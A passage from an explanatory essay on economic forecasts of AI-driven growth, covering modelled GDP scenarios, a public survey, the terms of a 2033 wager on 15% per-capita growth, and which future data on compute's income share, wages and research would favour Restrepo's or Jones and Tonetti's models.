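In the substantial scenario, AI directly raises productivity by about 3%. This makes investment more profitable, and the resulting 14% increase in capital accounts for most of the remaining rise in GDP. The gains therefore depend on how readily the economy can add capital. Other assumptions about how readily it can do so give gains of 21% to 43% in the extreme scenario.

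The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 in all three scenarios, so work that AI does not do still limits output. Growth still reaches 15% in the extreme scenario because AI spreads to so much work so quickly. But labour receives 45% of income even then, and compute is only part of the capital that receives the other 55%. The growth comes from a burst of rapid automation, and the model does not show that it would continue afterwards.

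Some omissions make the scenarios cautious. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and physical work holds back research, so faster discovery adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case. Other omissions have the opposite effect, since it also leaves out financial crises and the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less.

The public's expectations about AI imply growth close to the middle scenario. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model. The median result was 5.3% growth in 2030, although the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 10%.

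Moll and Imas consider annual growth of 4–5% a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, without calling it a forecast. Growth of 4.7% would double income in 15 years, while 16.6% would multiply it by ten. Besides their conditions about spending and demand, they think double-digit growth would require fast automation across the whole economy, explosive technological progress as AI takes over research, and no AI-driven cyberattacks that destroy a great deal of value.

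The condition about research is stricter than the theory requires. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, accumulating machines was enough for 18% growth after full automation, without faster technological progress. Moll and Imas's argument about timing is stronger, because full automation within 15 years would itself require very fast progress in AI and robotics. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports a slightly lower forecast than theirs from Gad Levanon, who expects growth to average 3–4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession.

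*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of Moll's wager on growth. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level reached at least a year earlier. A rebound from a recession would therefore not count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population.

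The three staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho. At these odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even if the probability of fast growth is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the probability is higher, and Moll's side lower. In November, EconoTimes reported different stakes and some different names, including Robin Hanson on the sceptical side, but the signed terms from August do not mention them.

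### Which results would favour which view

GDP growth over the next few years will not distinguish between the views very well. Growth of 5% in the early 2030s would be consistent with Moll's and Imas's views, but an economy on its way to the long run Restrepo describes could also grow at that rate. Moll could win his bet without disproving Restrepo's claim, which has no date attached. A year of 15% growth before 2034 would be faster than in either future that Jones and Tonetti simulated, and would count heavily against their assumptions about the pace of automation. But as the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario illustrates, such a year would not establish that compute alone can sustain growth.

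Compute's share of income is more informative. If it rose well past the 4.5% that information technology has reached, and kept rising as computing got cheaper, new uses of compute would be adding value faster than old uses were losing it. That would favour Restrepo's account. Jones and Tonetti's low elasticity of substitution implies that the share would rise while AI was spreading to new tasks, then fall back when the spread slowed. The increase so far is consistent with both accounts.

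Pay in jobs that AI cannot yet do would also help show which view is right. In the extreme scenario, wages outside office and professional work are 34% higher in 2030 than they would be without AI, because such work has become scarce. Restrepo and those who believe in weak links both expect pay to rise like this at first. If pay for wiring buildings then levelled off because robots could do the job for less, and output kept growing, Restrepo would be right about that link. If pay instead kept rising for decades while robots still could not do the work, that would support Jones and Tonetti.

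Growth that extra compute cannot explain would support the view that research matters as well as compute. Before full automation, chips and algorithms could improve faster and faster as AI does more of the research, without a matching increase in spending. After full automation, output per unit of compute settles at a constant in Restrepo's basic model, so if it kept rising, research would be adding to growth.

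The strictest test of Restrepo's central claim is possible only once AI has stopped spreading to new tasks, because until then growth could come from the spread itself. If output kept growing after that at close to the rate of compute, with little improvement in other technology, compute would be sufficient in his sense. If output levelled off while data centres kept expanding, a shortage of something else would be limiting growth.
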